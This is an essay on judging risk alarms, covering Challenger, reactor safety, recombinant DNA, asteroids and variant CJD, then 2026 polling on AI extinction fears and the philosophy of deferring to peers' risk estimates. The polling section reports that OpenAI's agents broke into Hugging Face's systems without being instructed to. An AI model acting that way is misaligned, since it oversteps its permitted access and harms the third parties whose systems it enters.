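The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

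NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011, and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. Two losses in 135 flights had a probability of about 24% if the engineers' risk estimate was right and about one in a million if the managers' was, a likelihood ratio of about 260,000 to 1 in favour of the engineers' estimate.

The engineers had seen specific signs of trouble. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to keep hot gas inside the Shuttle's two booster rockets, but on earlier flights gas had eaten into some of the rings or blown past them. In one case it had eaten a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing. The night before the launch,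 engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, which stiffens rubber, but their managers overruled them.

Managers also took comfort from the 24 flights that had returned safely. But if each flight carried a 1 in 100 risk, all 24 would still return safely 79% of the time, so the safe flights favoured the managers' figure by only 1.27 to 1. The damaged rings were much stronger evidence against that figure.

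NASA had a good base rate as well. Its range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials had rejected this reference class because most of those rockets carried no crew. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, and that great care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. At 1 in 100 per booster, we would expect 2.7 failures among the 270 shuttle boosters that flew, and one failed. This doesn't include the loss of Columbia in 2003, which happened after foam from the fuel tank hit its wing.

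The engineers disagreed about the Shuttle's main engines, though. The manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal failure per flight, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. No main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle. If the risk had been 2 in 100, the chance of no such failure would have been only 6.5%, so the consultant may have overestimated the risk. The manufacturer's engineers knew the engines best, but they were also judging their own product.

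*Feynman's Challenger appendix*, a blog post about both accidents, points out that NASA repeated its mistake with Columbia. Engineers recognised that the foam was dangerous, but managers dismissed their concern.

### Reactor safety

In 1975 America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. No large power reactor had yet melted down, so Rasmussen's team couldn't estimate the risk by counting accidents. They listed the sequences of failures that could lead to a meltdown, estimated how often each valve, pump and operator would fail, and multiplied the probabilities along each sequence. They then added the results to get a meltdown probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

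Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the team had underestimated how easily one event could disable several safeguards. If a reactor has two pumps that each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million attempts. But if a fire or flood disables both once in 10,000 attempts, they will fail together about a hundred times as often. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had started a fire of this kind.

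The Commission asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that Rasmussen's method was sound but that his team had greatly understated the uncertainty. It could not tell whether his estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Ten weeks later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

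One accident is only moderate evidence about a rate. By then, American power reactors had run for a total of roughly 450 years. The chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 2% at Rasmussen's rate, and 20% at a rate ten times higher, so the accident favoured the higher rate by about 9 to 1. Since then, one reactor at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima have had severe meltdowns. That makes five in about 20,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 4,000. Rasmussen estimated the risk for American designs, so the comparison is rough. But a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, the kind of shared failure his critics had worried about.

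Rasmussen's team also correctly warned that small leaks and human error were more likely to cause a meltdown than the huge pipe break that regulators had planned for. Three Mile Island began with a small leak. The containment building kept in most of the radioactivity, and a presidential commission expected any extra cancers to be too few to detect. So the critics' doubts about the probability were better founded than the public's fears about that accident's effects.

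### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing **recombinant DNA**. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters with DNA that could enter *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer. He put off the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten other prominent biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments.

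About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed that most experiments could resume, with stricter precautions for those with greater possible danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the agreement into formal rules in 1976.

The people who raised this alarm knew the techniques better than anyone, and they were asking for limits on their own research. They described exactly how a disaster could happen, but they had no measurements, and nobody could do more than guess at the probability.

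Researchers soon began to test the idea. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had been among the most worried, studied how well laboratory strains of *E. coli* survive outside the laboratory and concluded that they posed little danger. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease agreed that the standard strain could not accidentally become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found that the viral DNA was far less infectious than the ordinary virus. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1979 and again in the following years.

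Most signers of the 1974 letter were experts on DNA, but few had studied how diseases spread. They were good at judging whether somebody could build the bacteria, but much worse at judging whether the bacteria would start an epidemic. This is another example of what Kahneman and Klein called fractionated expertise.

### Asteroid impacts

In the late 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long a thin layer of clay near Gubbio, Italy, had taken to form. The clay dates from about 66 million years ago, when the dinosaurs disappeared. Walter's father Luis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. With the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, they found about 30 times the usual amount. In 1980 the four proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth and thrown up enough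 dust to darken the sky.

Many palaeontologists rejected for years Luis Alvarez's idea that an asteroid impact killed off the dinosaurs. Other laboratories found extra iridium in rocks of the same age around the world, and in 1991 geologists identified a buried crater of the right age at Chicxulub in Mexico. Alvarez was a newcomer to the study of extinctions, but other people could check his claim without trusting his judgement.

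The discovery made people take the present danger more seriously. In 1994 the astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated that an American had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an impact. Most of that risk came from very rare collisions that would kill a large part of humanity. NASA then set out to find 90% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and had done so by 2011. None of those it found was on course to hit the Earth within the next century. In 2010 a panel of the National Research Council, an American scientific body, estimated that impacts would kill an average of 91 people a year. For each person, that is a risk of about 1 in a million over a 75-year life.

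The estimated risk from large asteroids fell because astronomers learned where most of them were going, not because the asteroids became less dangerous. Both the earlier alarm and the later reassurance were reasonable. Suppose there are 1,000 large asteroids, each equally likely to be on a collision course. Once astronomers have found 900 and shown that they will miss Earth, only a tenth of the original risk remains.

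### Variant CJD

Mad cow disease spread among British cattle in the 1980s through feed containing the remains of other cattle. In 1989 a government working party chaired by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged that the disease was most unlikely to affect people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning.

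In March 1996 doctors at Britain's surveillance unit for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease, reported ten unusual cases. The patients were much younger than most people with CJD, and their brains showed a distinctive pattern of damage. The most likely cause of this new disease, **variant CJD**, was infected beef.

Researchers knew that people had probably eaten hundreds of thousands of infected cattle, but they didn't know how infectious the meat was or how long the disease took to appear. With so few deaths, they couldn't tell whether the epidemic was small and nearly over or huge and just beginning. In 1997 Simon Cousens and colleagues calculated in *Nature* that the total could be from 75 to 80,000 cases. Later projections had upper limits of more than 100,000.

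Deaths in the UK peaked at 28 in 2000 and fell to 9 in 2004, and no year since has had more than 5. A huge epidemic would have kept growing, so each year with few deaths lowered the upper limit on estimates of the total. By 2003 one group of researchers expected about 40 more deaths and no more than about 540. The UK total is now 178.

The 178 deaths fall within the predicted range, near the bottom. People sometimes remember the prediction as a failed forecast of 80,000 deaths, but that was the top of the range. The doctors were right that the disease had spread to people, and the officials who had reassured the public were wrong. The most frightening ideas about its scale also seem to have been wrong, though more cases could still appear, because tests on stored appendixes suggest that about 1 in 2,000 people in Britain carry the abnormal protein without being ill.

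### Harm that precautions may have prevented

If people respond to a warning and nothing bad happens, the warning may have been wrong or the response may have worked. Suppose there is no danger if the warning is false, and a 50% chance of disaster if it is correct and nobody acts. If nobody acts and no disaster follows, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.5, or 2 to 1 in favour of a false alarm. But if people take precautions that would reduce a real danger from 50% to 5%, a safe outcome favours a false alarm by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05 to 1.

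Britain banned the feed that spread mad cow disease in 1988, kept cattle brains and spinal cords out of human food from 1989, and slaughtered millions of older cattle after 1996. More people would probably have died without these measures, so the 178 deaths understate how dangerous the meat was. But the measures could not protect people who had already eaten infected beef, so they cannot explain why so few of those people died. The most likely reason is that people do not catch the disease easily.

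The first few safe years of recombinant DNA research showed little about how dangerous it was, because laboratories were keeping the riskier experiments under strict containment. Once the US National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules, biologists around the world did a vast number of experiments with fewer precautions, and no epidemic is known to have resulted. That is good evidence that ordinary experiments were never very dangerous, but weaker evidence about work on germs that already cause disease, where strict rules remain.

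Reactor operators retrained their staff and changed their equipment after Three Mile Island, and no American power reactor has melted down since. Because of those changes, the later record can't prove that the reactors of 1979 were safe. Prevention can't explain the fall in the estimated risk from asteroids, however, because no space agency has yet had to deflect one that was going to hit Earth.

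This reasoning can also make a false alarm impossible to refute, because its supporters can always credit precautions for the absence of disaster. They need separate evidence that the precautions worked. They could compare places that took precautions with places that didn't, look for accidents that the precautions narrowly prevented, or see what happens when people lift the restrictions. If AI kills nobody by 2036, the people who issued warnings in 2026 will need the same kind of evidence before they can claim success. Their critics will have to show that the companies and governments would have been just as safe without the new safeguards.

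### Why the public can become worried without new evidence

The psychologist Paul Slovic, working with Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, asked risk experts and members of a civic group, the League of Women Voters, to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The League members ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts considered X-rays riskier than the League members did, ranking them seventh rather than twenty-second.

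The League members thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, but that a bad year could be far worse. So their disagreement with the experts was not simply a mistake about the number of deaths. The experts' rankings mostly followed expected yearly deaths, while the League members also cared about other qualities of the risk.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic grouped these qualities into two main factors. **Dread** is high when a danger seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, or falls on people who didn't choose it. **Unfamiliarity** is high when a danger is new, invisible or poorly understood by science, or when its effects are delayed. People generally wanted stricter regulation of the technologies they dreaded more. Slovic also argued that an accident can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. His example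 was Three Mile Island, which killed nobody directly but led to expensive new rules and greater opposition to nuclear power.

Advanced AI would probably score high on both factors, so we should expect many people to worry even if the risk is small. Their concern can still be rational. A government can reasonably spend more on avoiding one disaster that kills a million people than on avoiding a million separate deaths. But people who report more concern after hearing a vivid story about AI may have learned that the possible outcome is dreadful without learning that it is likely.

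Worry about a danger can also create more worry, as the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge a danger as more likely when examples come to mind easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In an **availability cascade**, one person's alarm makes the danger easier to imagine, so other people express alarm, which makes it easier still to imagine. Some of these people infer from others' worry that there is reason to worry. Others have doubts but hide them to avoid seeming foolish or heartless.

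One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the television programme 60 Minutes reported that it could give children cancer. Some schools stopped serving apples, sales fell sharply, and the manufacturer soon withdrew the chemical. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the public had greatly overestimated the danger.

Widespread agreement may rest on very little evidence. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each person privately sees one clue that has a two-thirds chance of being right. People announce their opinions in turn, and anyone who is undecided follows their own clue. The first two people see clues that point to danger, and both say the technology is dangerous. Each clue has a likelihood ratio of 2, so the third person starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of danger. Even if her own clue points to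 safety, the odds are still 2 to 1 in favor of danger, so she agrees with the others, and everyone after her does the same for the same reason.

A thousand people may call a technology dangerous based on just two clues. If the technology is safe, the first two people will both be misled one time in nine. The same calculation applies to a false belief that something is safe. NASA officials, for example, kept citing earlier decisions to fly with damaged O-rings as reasons to fly again.

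### Whether opinion about AI shifted in 2026

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults between 23 and 27 October 2025. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become impossible to control.

Pollsters asked again in September 2026, after the disclosures that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the warnings from Anthropic employees. In a poll of 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would eventually destroy humanity: 17% called it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In another poll later that month, 73% said they were concerned that future AI could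 threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The three polls asked different questions, so the percentages could have risen from 53% to 63% to 73% without anyone changing their mind. A person who put the risk at 10% throughout could truthfully have said in October that destruction was unlikely, in September that the risk was moderate, and two weeks later that she was concerned. The polls therefore don't establish SmarterArticles's claim that the September news "did move the numbers".

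A poll from between those dates shows the problem. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Anyone who put all four results in one series would conclude that belief in an AI catastrophe halved in seven months and then more than doubled in under four.

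| Poll | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | adults | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | registered voters | extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, mid-September 2026 | adults | at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, late September 2026 | adults | concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

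Only a repeated question can show whether opinion has changed, and Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. In April and November 2023, the polling company YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 43% of 1,989 adults in November (YouGov, 2023).

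YouGov polled on the subject again in September 2026, apparently with the same question. Concern had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If about a quarter of adults are liberals and nobody else changed, the national figure would have risen by about five points.

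So the increase since 2023 is probably real. But these figures are three years apart, so they can't show how much of it came after the attack on Hugging Face. The split also suggests that politics strongly influenced the change. President Trump has dismissed fears of extinction, and liberals may have become more worried partly because they distrust him and the AI companies. Or both sides may have seen the same evidence, and conservatives may have discounted it because of what he said. Either way, the change doesn't simply measure how dangerous AI has become.

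Questions about AI in general provide better evidence on timing. In late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from its March poll. The attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from Anthropic employees both came between those polls. If these events had greatly changed how people felt about AI, we might expect this figure to have moved too, although people could become more afraid of extinction without expecting more harm in daily life.

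For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the same 1,241 people answered surveys in February–March and June–July, which is a particularly good design for measuring changes in opinion. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 41.9% to 39.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The surveys did detect a change on another question, with opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rising from 48.9% to 60.6% over the same four months. Interviewing ended on 19 July, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible for the attack, so the survey would make an excellent baseline if the Center interviewed the same people again.

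YouGov also twice asked people to choose words for their feelings about advances in AI. In March 2025, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned" (YouGov, 2025), and both percentages were the same a year later (YouGov, 2026). The share choosing "skeptical" fell from 44% to 38%, only slightly more than chance could explain.

| Repeated question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 |
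| The same, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 |
| "Concerned" about advances in AI (YouGov and YouGov) | 47% in March 2025 | 47% in March–April 2026 |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 41.9% in February–March 2026 | 39.5% in June–July 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll (2026)) | 56% in April 2025 | 70% in March 2026 |

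The largest change in the table after the liberals' is about jobs. It came before the events of the summer, and it shows that people who are worried about AI may not be thinking about extinction. The research organisation Pew regularly asks Americans whether they feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that about half were more concerned, and that young adults had become more wary and feared for their jobs. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in August 2023, and was also 52% in 2026. Almost all of the rise came in the year after ChatGPT appeared, although SmarterArticles describes it as steady from 2021 to 2026. Overall concern stayed about the same over the following three years, even though AI systems became far more capable.

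Even people worried about serious harm from AI may not be thinking of AI acting by itself. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

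How a pollster presents the choices also affects the answers. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, 9–16% included AI, while 53–65% included nuclear war. In Jain's poll, just 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Many people seem willing to agree that AI could end humanity when a pollster brings it up, but would rarely raise it themselves.

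The evidence therefore points to a rise in concern about extinction since 2023, mostly among liberals. It doesn't show that the intrusions by AI agents caused a sudden shift in opinion. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests in its headline that opinion was changing in September, which may be true. Repeating the October 2025 question word for word would be the simplest way to check.

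### What made some alarms informative

In the five historical cases, risk assessments changed mainly because of new measurements. The damaged O-rings, the iridium in the clay, the mice exposed to altered bacteria and the yearly deaths from variant CJD all gave people new information about the danger itself. Each measurement could have come out differently. If the clay had contained an ordinary amount of iridium, the Alvarezes would have had no reason to propose an impact.

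Naming the mechanism behind a risk helps because other people then know what to measure. Berg and his colleagues feared that bacteria carrying viral DNA would survive outside the laboratory and infect people. They were largely wrong, but their fear was specific enough for researchers to find this out within five years. If they had warned only that biology was advancing dangerously fast, no experiment could have tested the claim.

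People's knowledge was most useful when it matched the uncertain part of the question. The booster engineers understood seals, and the doctors in Edinburgh knew what ordinary CJD looked like. Specialists in infectious disease could correct the DNA experts because the disagreement had become about infection. The number and fame of those who raised an alarm were a much worse guide. James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter, while few people outside the Shuttle programme had heard of the engineers who tried to stop Challenger's launch.

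Risk assessments can change without new measurements. The Lewis group mainly reread Rasmussen's study and found that he had been too confident. They had no better estimate, but they identified specific weaknesses in his calculations. A critic who finds a specific flaw in an argument about AI likewise deserves attention even without a better estimate, whether the flaw makes the risk look too high or too low.

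By these standards, the attack on Hugging Face was more informative than the public alarm that followed in September. It showed that AI agents would break into another company's systems without being told to, which some people had doubted. Coxon's resignation post reached far more people, but it contained no new measurement of the danger. Hubinger did name a mechanism, AI systems that improve their successors, and researchers can measure how much of that work the systems already do. It is harder to test safely whether the resulting systems would kill people, and neither the attack nor the polls provide much evidence about that.

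## When to defer to other people's estimates

Nobody can yet measure whether superhuman AI would kill people, so most estimates of the risk depend partly on what other people think. Suppose a reader studies the arguments and puts the risk at 1%, then learns that someone equally careful puts it at 20%. Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s about how much she should change her estimate in a case like this.

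### The argument for moving

The case for changing her estimate has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The other person has the same evidence as you and is equally good at judging it.
2. Nothing independent of the dispute suggests that they made the mistake and you didn't.
3. So you should think the mistake is about as likely to be yours, and move your estimate towards theirs.

Someone who fits the first premise is an **epistemic peer**. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), one peer may know more while the other is less biased or has spent longer on the problem, as long as they are equally likely to be right. On the **equal weight view**, you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own.

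The best-known example comes from Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five friends split a restaurant bill and add a 20% tip. One works out in his head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. When these two have disagreed in the past, each has been right equally often, and tonight neither is tired, drunk or unusually confident. Christensen concludes that both should now treat the two answers as roughly equally likely. (They shouldn't settle on $44, which neither of them calculated.)

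Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton University, argues that someone who disagrees with an equally good judge should be 50% confident of being right. He imagines two such judges watching a long series of horse races, one of whom is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she will believe she was right about 70 times and conclude that she is the better judge, which Elga thinks is absurd because she hasn't checked a single result.

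Under the second premise, people can still dismiss some answers. If the friend at the restaurant says $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other diner can ignore it. He has checked that one share can't exceed the total, and he knows that such checks go wrong far less often than mental arithmetic. But he can't reason that the answer is $43, so his friend must be wrong, because that assumes what they disagree about.

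High confidence alone isn't enough either. In another of Christensen's examples, a friend holds one of a million lottery tickets. Three numbers on the ticket add up to the number she has entered in the draw. A man adds them and finds that she has lost, but she adds them and announces that she has won. Suppose each of them gets 1% of sums wrong, and a wrong sum has a one in a million chance of matching the winning number. The odds that she has won are then

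1/1,000,000 × 0.99/0.00000001 × 0.01/1 ≈ 1

or about even. The first term is the odds before anyone added, the second is the likelihood ratio for her announcement, and the third is the ratio for his result. He was almost certain that she had lost, and he should now be about 50% sure. Likewise, someone who is 99.9% sure that AI won't kill everyone can't dismiss a peer just by pointing to that confidence.

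### Kelly's reply

Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view ignores the evidence once people have formed opinions about it. If one person gives a claim 80% and another gives it 20%, the view implies that both should move to 50%, whatever the evidence supports. But if the evidence supports 20%, the second person judged it correctly, and it seems wrong that she should move as far as the first.

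Two people can also reinforce each other's mistakes. If the evidence supports 30% and they say 70% and 90%, it is reasonable, under the equal weight view, for both to settle on 80%. Kelly thinks the right estimate depends on the original evidence as well as on what people have concluded from it.

He still thinks a peer's opinion deserves some weight. In *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), he argued that a peer's disagreement does not by itself undermine a conclusion reached after thorough study. He later changed his mind, and gave the example of a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to several colleagues. Each separately tells her it is unsound. She is right, but she should become less certain, because she knows she sometimes makes mistakes.

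Kelly is right that agreement can't correct a misreading of the evidence. But his view is hard to apply, because people who have misread the evidence often feel just as sure as people who have read it correctly. In the restaurant case, his view favours the diner who added correctly, but neither diner knows who that is until somebody checks the sum.

### Two people a hundredfold apart

There is no calculator for the risk of an AI catastrophe. A researcher might put the risk that AI will cause human extinction this century at 20%, and an economist might put it at 0.2%.

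| Step | Researcher | Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds superhuman AI this century | 80% | 40% |
| If so, people lose control of it | 50% | 5% |
| If they lose control, everyone dies | 50% | 10% |
| All three | 20% | 0.2% |

The equal weight view doesn't give a single answer here. Averaging his overall estimate of 0.2% and hers of 20% gives 10.1%. Averaging their estimates for each step and then multiplying the averages gives about 5%. They could also use the geometric mean of their overall estimates, 2%, which is ten times his estimate and a tenth of hers.

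It is also unclear whether they are peers. Elga describes a similar problem in which two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most such questions. So even before they discuss abortion, Ann doesn't expect Beth to be right as often as she is herself. If Ann set aside the related questions too, she would have almost nothing left to judge Beth by. Elga concludes that the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to change her view.

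The economist could say the same about the researcher. He thinks she trusts long speculative arguments too much, while she thinks he relies too much on the history of ordinary technologies. By Elga's reasoning, both could keep their estimates. That is suspiciously convenient, because sceptics and worried people would each defer only to their own side. Elga replies that people should still listen to opposing arguments. He adds that if Ann and Beth disagreed only about abortion and a few closely linked questions, Ann might well count Beth as a peer and would then have to give her view significant weight.

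Christensen's version is more demanding. If the economist distrusts the researcher only because of what she thinks about AI, he has no independent reason to think that she is the one who is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people who can't tell which of them is better placed to judge should respond much as peers would. That seems the better rule for AI, since otherwise neither side would ever have to learn from the other.

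The economist can apply it one step at a time. If he trusts AI experts on AI progress and adopts her 80% for the first step, his estimate rises only to 0.4%. If he also averages their estimates for the other two steps, it rises to 6.6%. Almost all of the change depends on whether he treats her as a peer on losing control and its consequences.

Perhaps both estimates are reasonable. Kelly thinks the same evidence can support slightly different probabilities, though a hundredfold gap is not slight. Christensen disagrees with Kelly and gives the example of two doctors who study the same patient. One thinks illness A is 65% likely, the other thinks it is 35% likely, and the treatment for A is excruciating. Christensen argues that the first doctor would be wrong to order the treatment while admitting that his colleague's opinion is equally well supported. A government that accepted both estimates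 as reasonable would still have to decide what to do.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

Most people know less than the experts on either side of the debate and must choose between them without being able to check their work. The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence they can use: the experts' arguments, their interests, their track records, appraisals of their expertise, and agreement from other experts.

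A layperson can't check every technical claim, but she can see whether an expert answers objections or just repeats himself. This test is more useful for AI risk than for particle physics, because much of the dispute is about how companies and governments behave. It probably won't settle the matter, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, both sides could summarise each other's best arguments, so they didn't disagree simply because they were ignorant of the other's case.

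Agreement among experts is valuable if they reached their conclusions separately, but a hundred people who repeat their teacher's opinion add nothing to it. In AI Impacts' latest survey, about half of the researchers put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, but a quarter put it at 1% or less. The survey is good evidence that the worry is not confined to a fringe, but the answers vary too widely to strongly support any particular number.

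Prizes, degrees and university posts reflect other experts' judgments. A layperson can use them to rule out people who don't understand the technology, but not to decide which of the remaining experts is right. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun have credentials that show they understand machine learning, but they disagree about the danger, and no prize committee was judging their ability to predict it.

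Knowing experts' interests helps even less, because money and reputation push some experts towards alarm and others towards reassurance. Track records would be the best evidence, but they exist only for related questions such as how fast AI will improve. So Goldman's list gives a layperson some guidance on whom to believe about AI progress, but very little about extinction.

### Lewis's case for strong modesty

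*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that you should usually pay "scarcely any attention to what you find the most persuasive view" and instead adopt what an idealised consensus of experts would say. In this strong form of **epistemic modesty**, the opinions of your peers and superiors almost entirely determine your own.

One reason to give weight to other people's estimates is that judgements contain random errors, as measurements do, and averaging reduces them. If 100 equally accurate people make independent errors, the error in their average will typically be about a tenth of one person's. Someone who ignores the other 99 because her own view feels more convincing discards most of the information. But averaging doesn't remove an error that everybody shares.

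Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also published in 2017. He argued that we should trust an institution or a market when somebody would gain by correcting its mistakes. An amateur shouldn't expect to outguess the price of a large company's shares, because professionals would already have profited from any obvious error. But Yudkowsky thought he could tell that Japan's central bank was creating too little money. The bank's officials didn't suffer personally from bad policy, and no outsider could make money by correcting it. The bank later loosened its policy, and he took the results as support for his view. But he had got the idea from economists who criticised the bank, so he had mainly chosen well between experts.

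Yudkowsky also suspected that modesty appeals to people partly because of self-doubt and worries about status. He acknowledged that an idea should first be judged on its merits, and people's motives for modesty don't show that it is mistaken. On LessWrong, where Lewis posted his essay as Thrasymachus, one commenter hoped readers wouldn't assume that Yudkowsky was attacking only this strong version of modesty.

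Yudkowsky's test for deferring to an estimate, such as a share price, is whether people can profit by correcting its errors. The average opinion on AI catastrophe fails this test. No one can profit by correcting an estimate that is too low, because a person who bets on extinction can't collect, and people who correct one that is too high earn little. Yudkowsky's own near-certainty of catastrophe fails the test for the same reasons, so even if he shows that the experts are unreliable, he still has to show that his estimate is better.

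### Choosing whom to defer to

A person who defers to others on AI risk still has to use her own judgement to choose whom to defer to. Machine learning researchers gave a median of 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey, superforecasters gave 2.4% in 2026, and AI safety researchers gave about 30% in a 2021 survey. The questions were different, but her choice of group makes a large difference to her answer.

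Choosing a good adviser is often easier than answering a question yourself. Patients with no medical training can find a competent surgeon by asking how many of her operations succeed. Nobody who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe has a comparable success rate to check. Someone who prefers safety researchers to superforecasters must already believe that knowing how AI systems fail matters more than skill at forecasting, and that is part of what the two groups disagree about.

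A similar problem affects the equal weight view itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many philosophers reject the view, so anyone who holds it must become less sure of it. A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a shorter version of Lewis's essay, likewise asked what a modest person should do if the experts on knowledge reject strong modesty. Christensen joked in an interview (*Disagreement*, 3:16 AM) that he was probably a bit more confident in his view than it allows. This problem is a good reason not to follow the equal weight view mechanically, but it doesn't prove the view false, since a rule can be correct even if disagreement prevents people from being sure of it.

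### 80,000 Hours and the specialists

In 2017 the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated a 1–10% risk of a "severe, even existential catastrophe" caused by machine intelligence within 100 years. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later complained that this range excluded the views of most specialists. He believed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations saw a greater than 10% chance that unsolved safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future.

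Bensinger argued that a careers guide in an ordinary technical field would never contradict so many specialists without telling its readers. He also thought uncertainty about AI should have widened the range in both directions, and he saw a broader pattern of people publishing low numbers to avoid sounding alarmist.

His own figure of 80% was a guess based on private correspondence. Another participant in the discussion doubted it and proposed a bet. Bensinger then ran the 2021 survey. The typical answer was about 30%, well above 80,000 Hours' range, although one commenter thought Bensinger had expected a slightly higher answer.

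But machine learning researchers had given a median of 5% in an earlier survey, which is near the middle of 80,000 Hours' range of 1–10%. 80,000 Hours could have arrived at that range by deferring to them, so the dispute was partly about which group counts as the specialists. The estimates were also for different events, because Bensinger's claim had no deadline. A person could consistently put the risk at 8% within a century and 15% over all time.

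Joe Carlsmith, whose report on AI risk had prompted the discussion, replied that safety researchers don't have the same standing as the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, partly because people who are already worried choose to work on safety. Another commenter noted that it isn't obvious which way to correct for this. If people join the field because chance errors made them too worried, their estimates are too high. But if some people notice a real danger sooner than others, the early recruits may be more accurate than everybody else.

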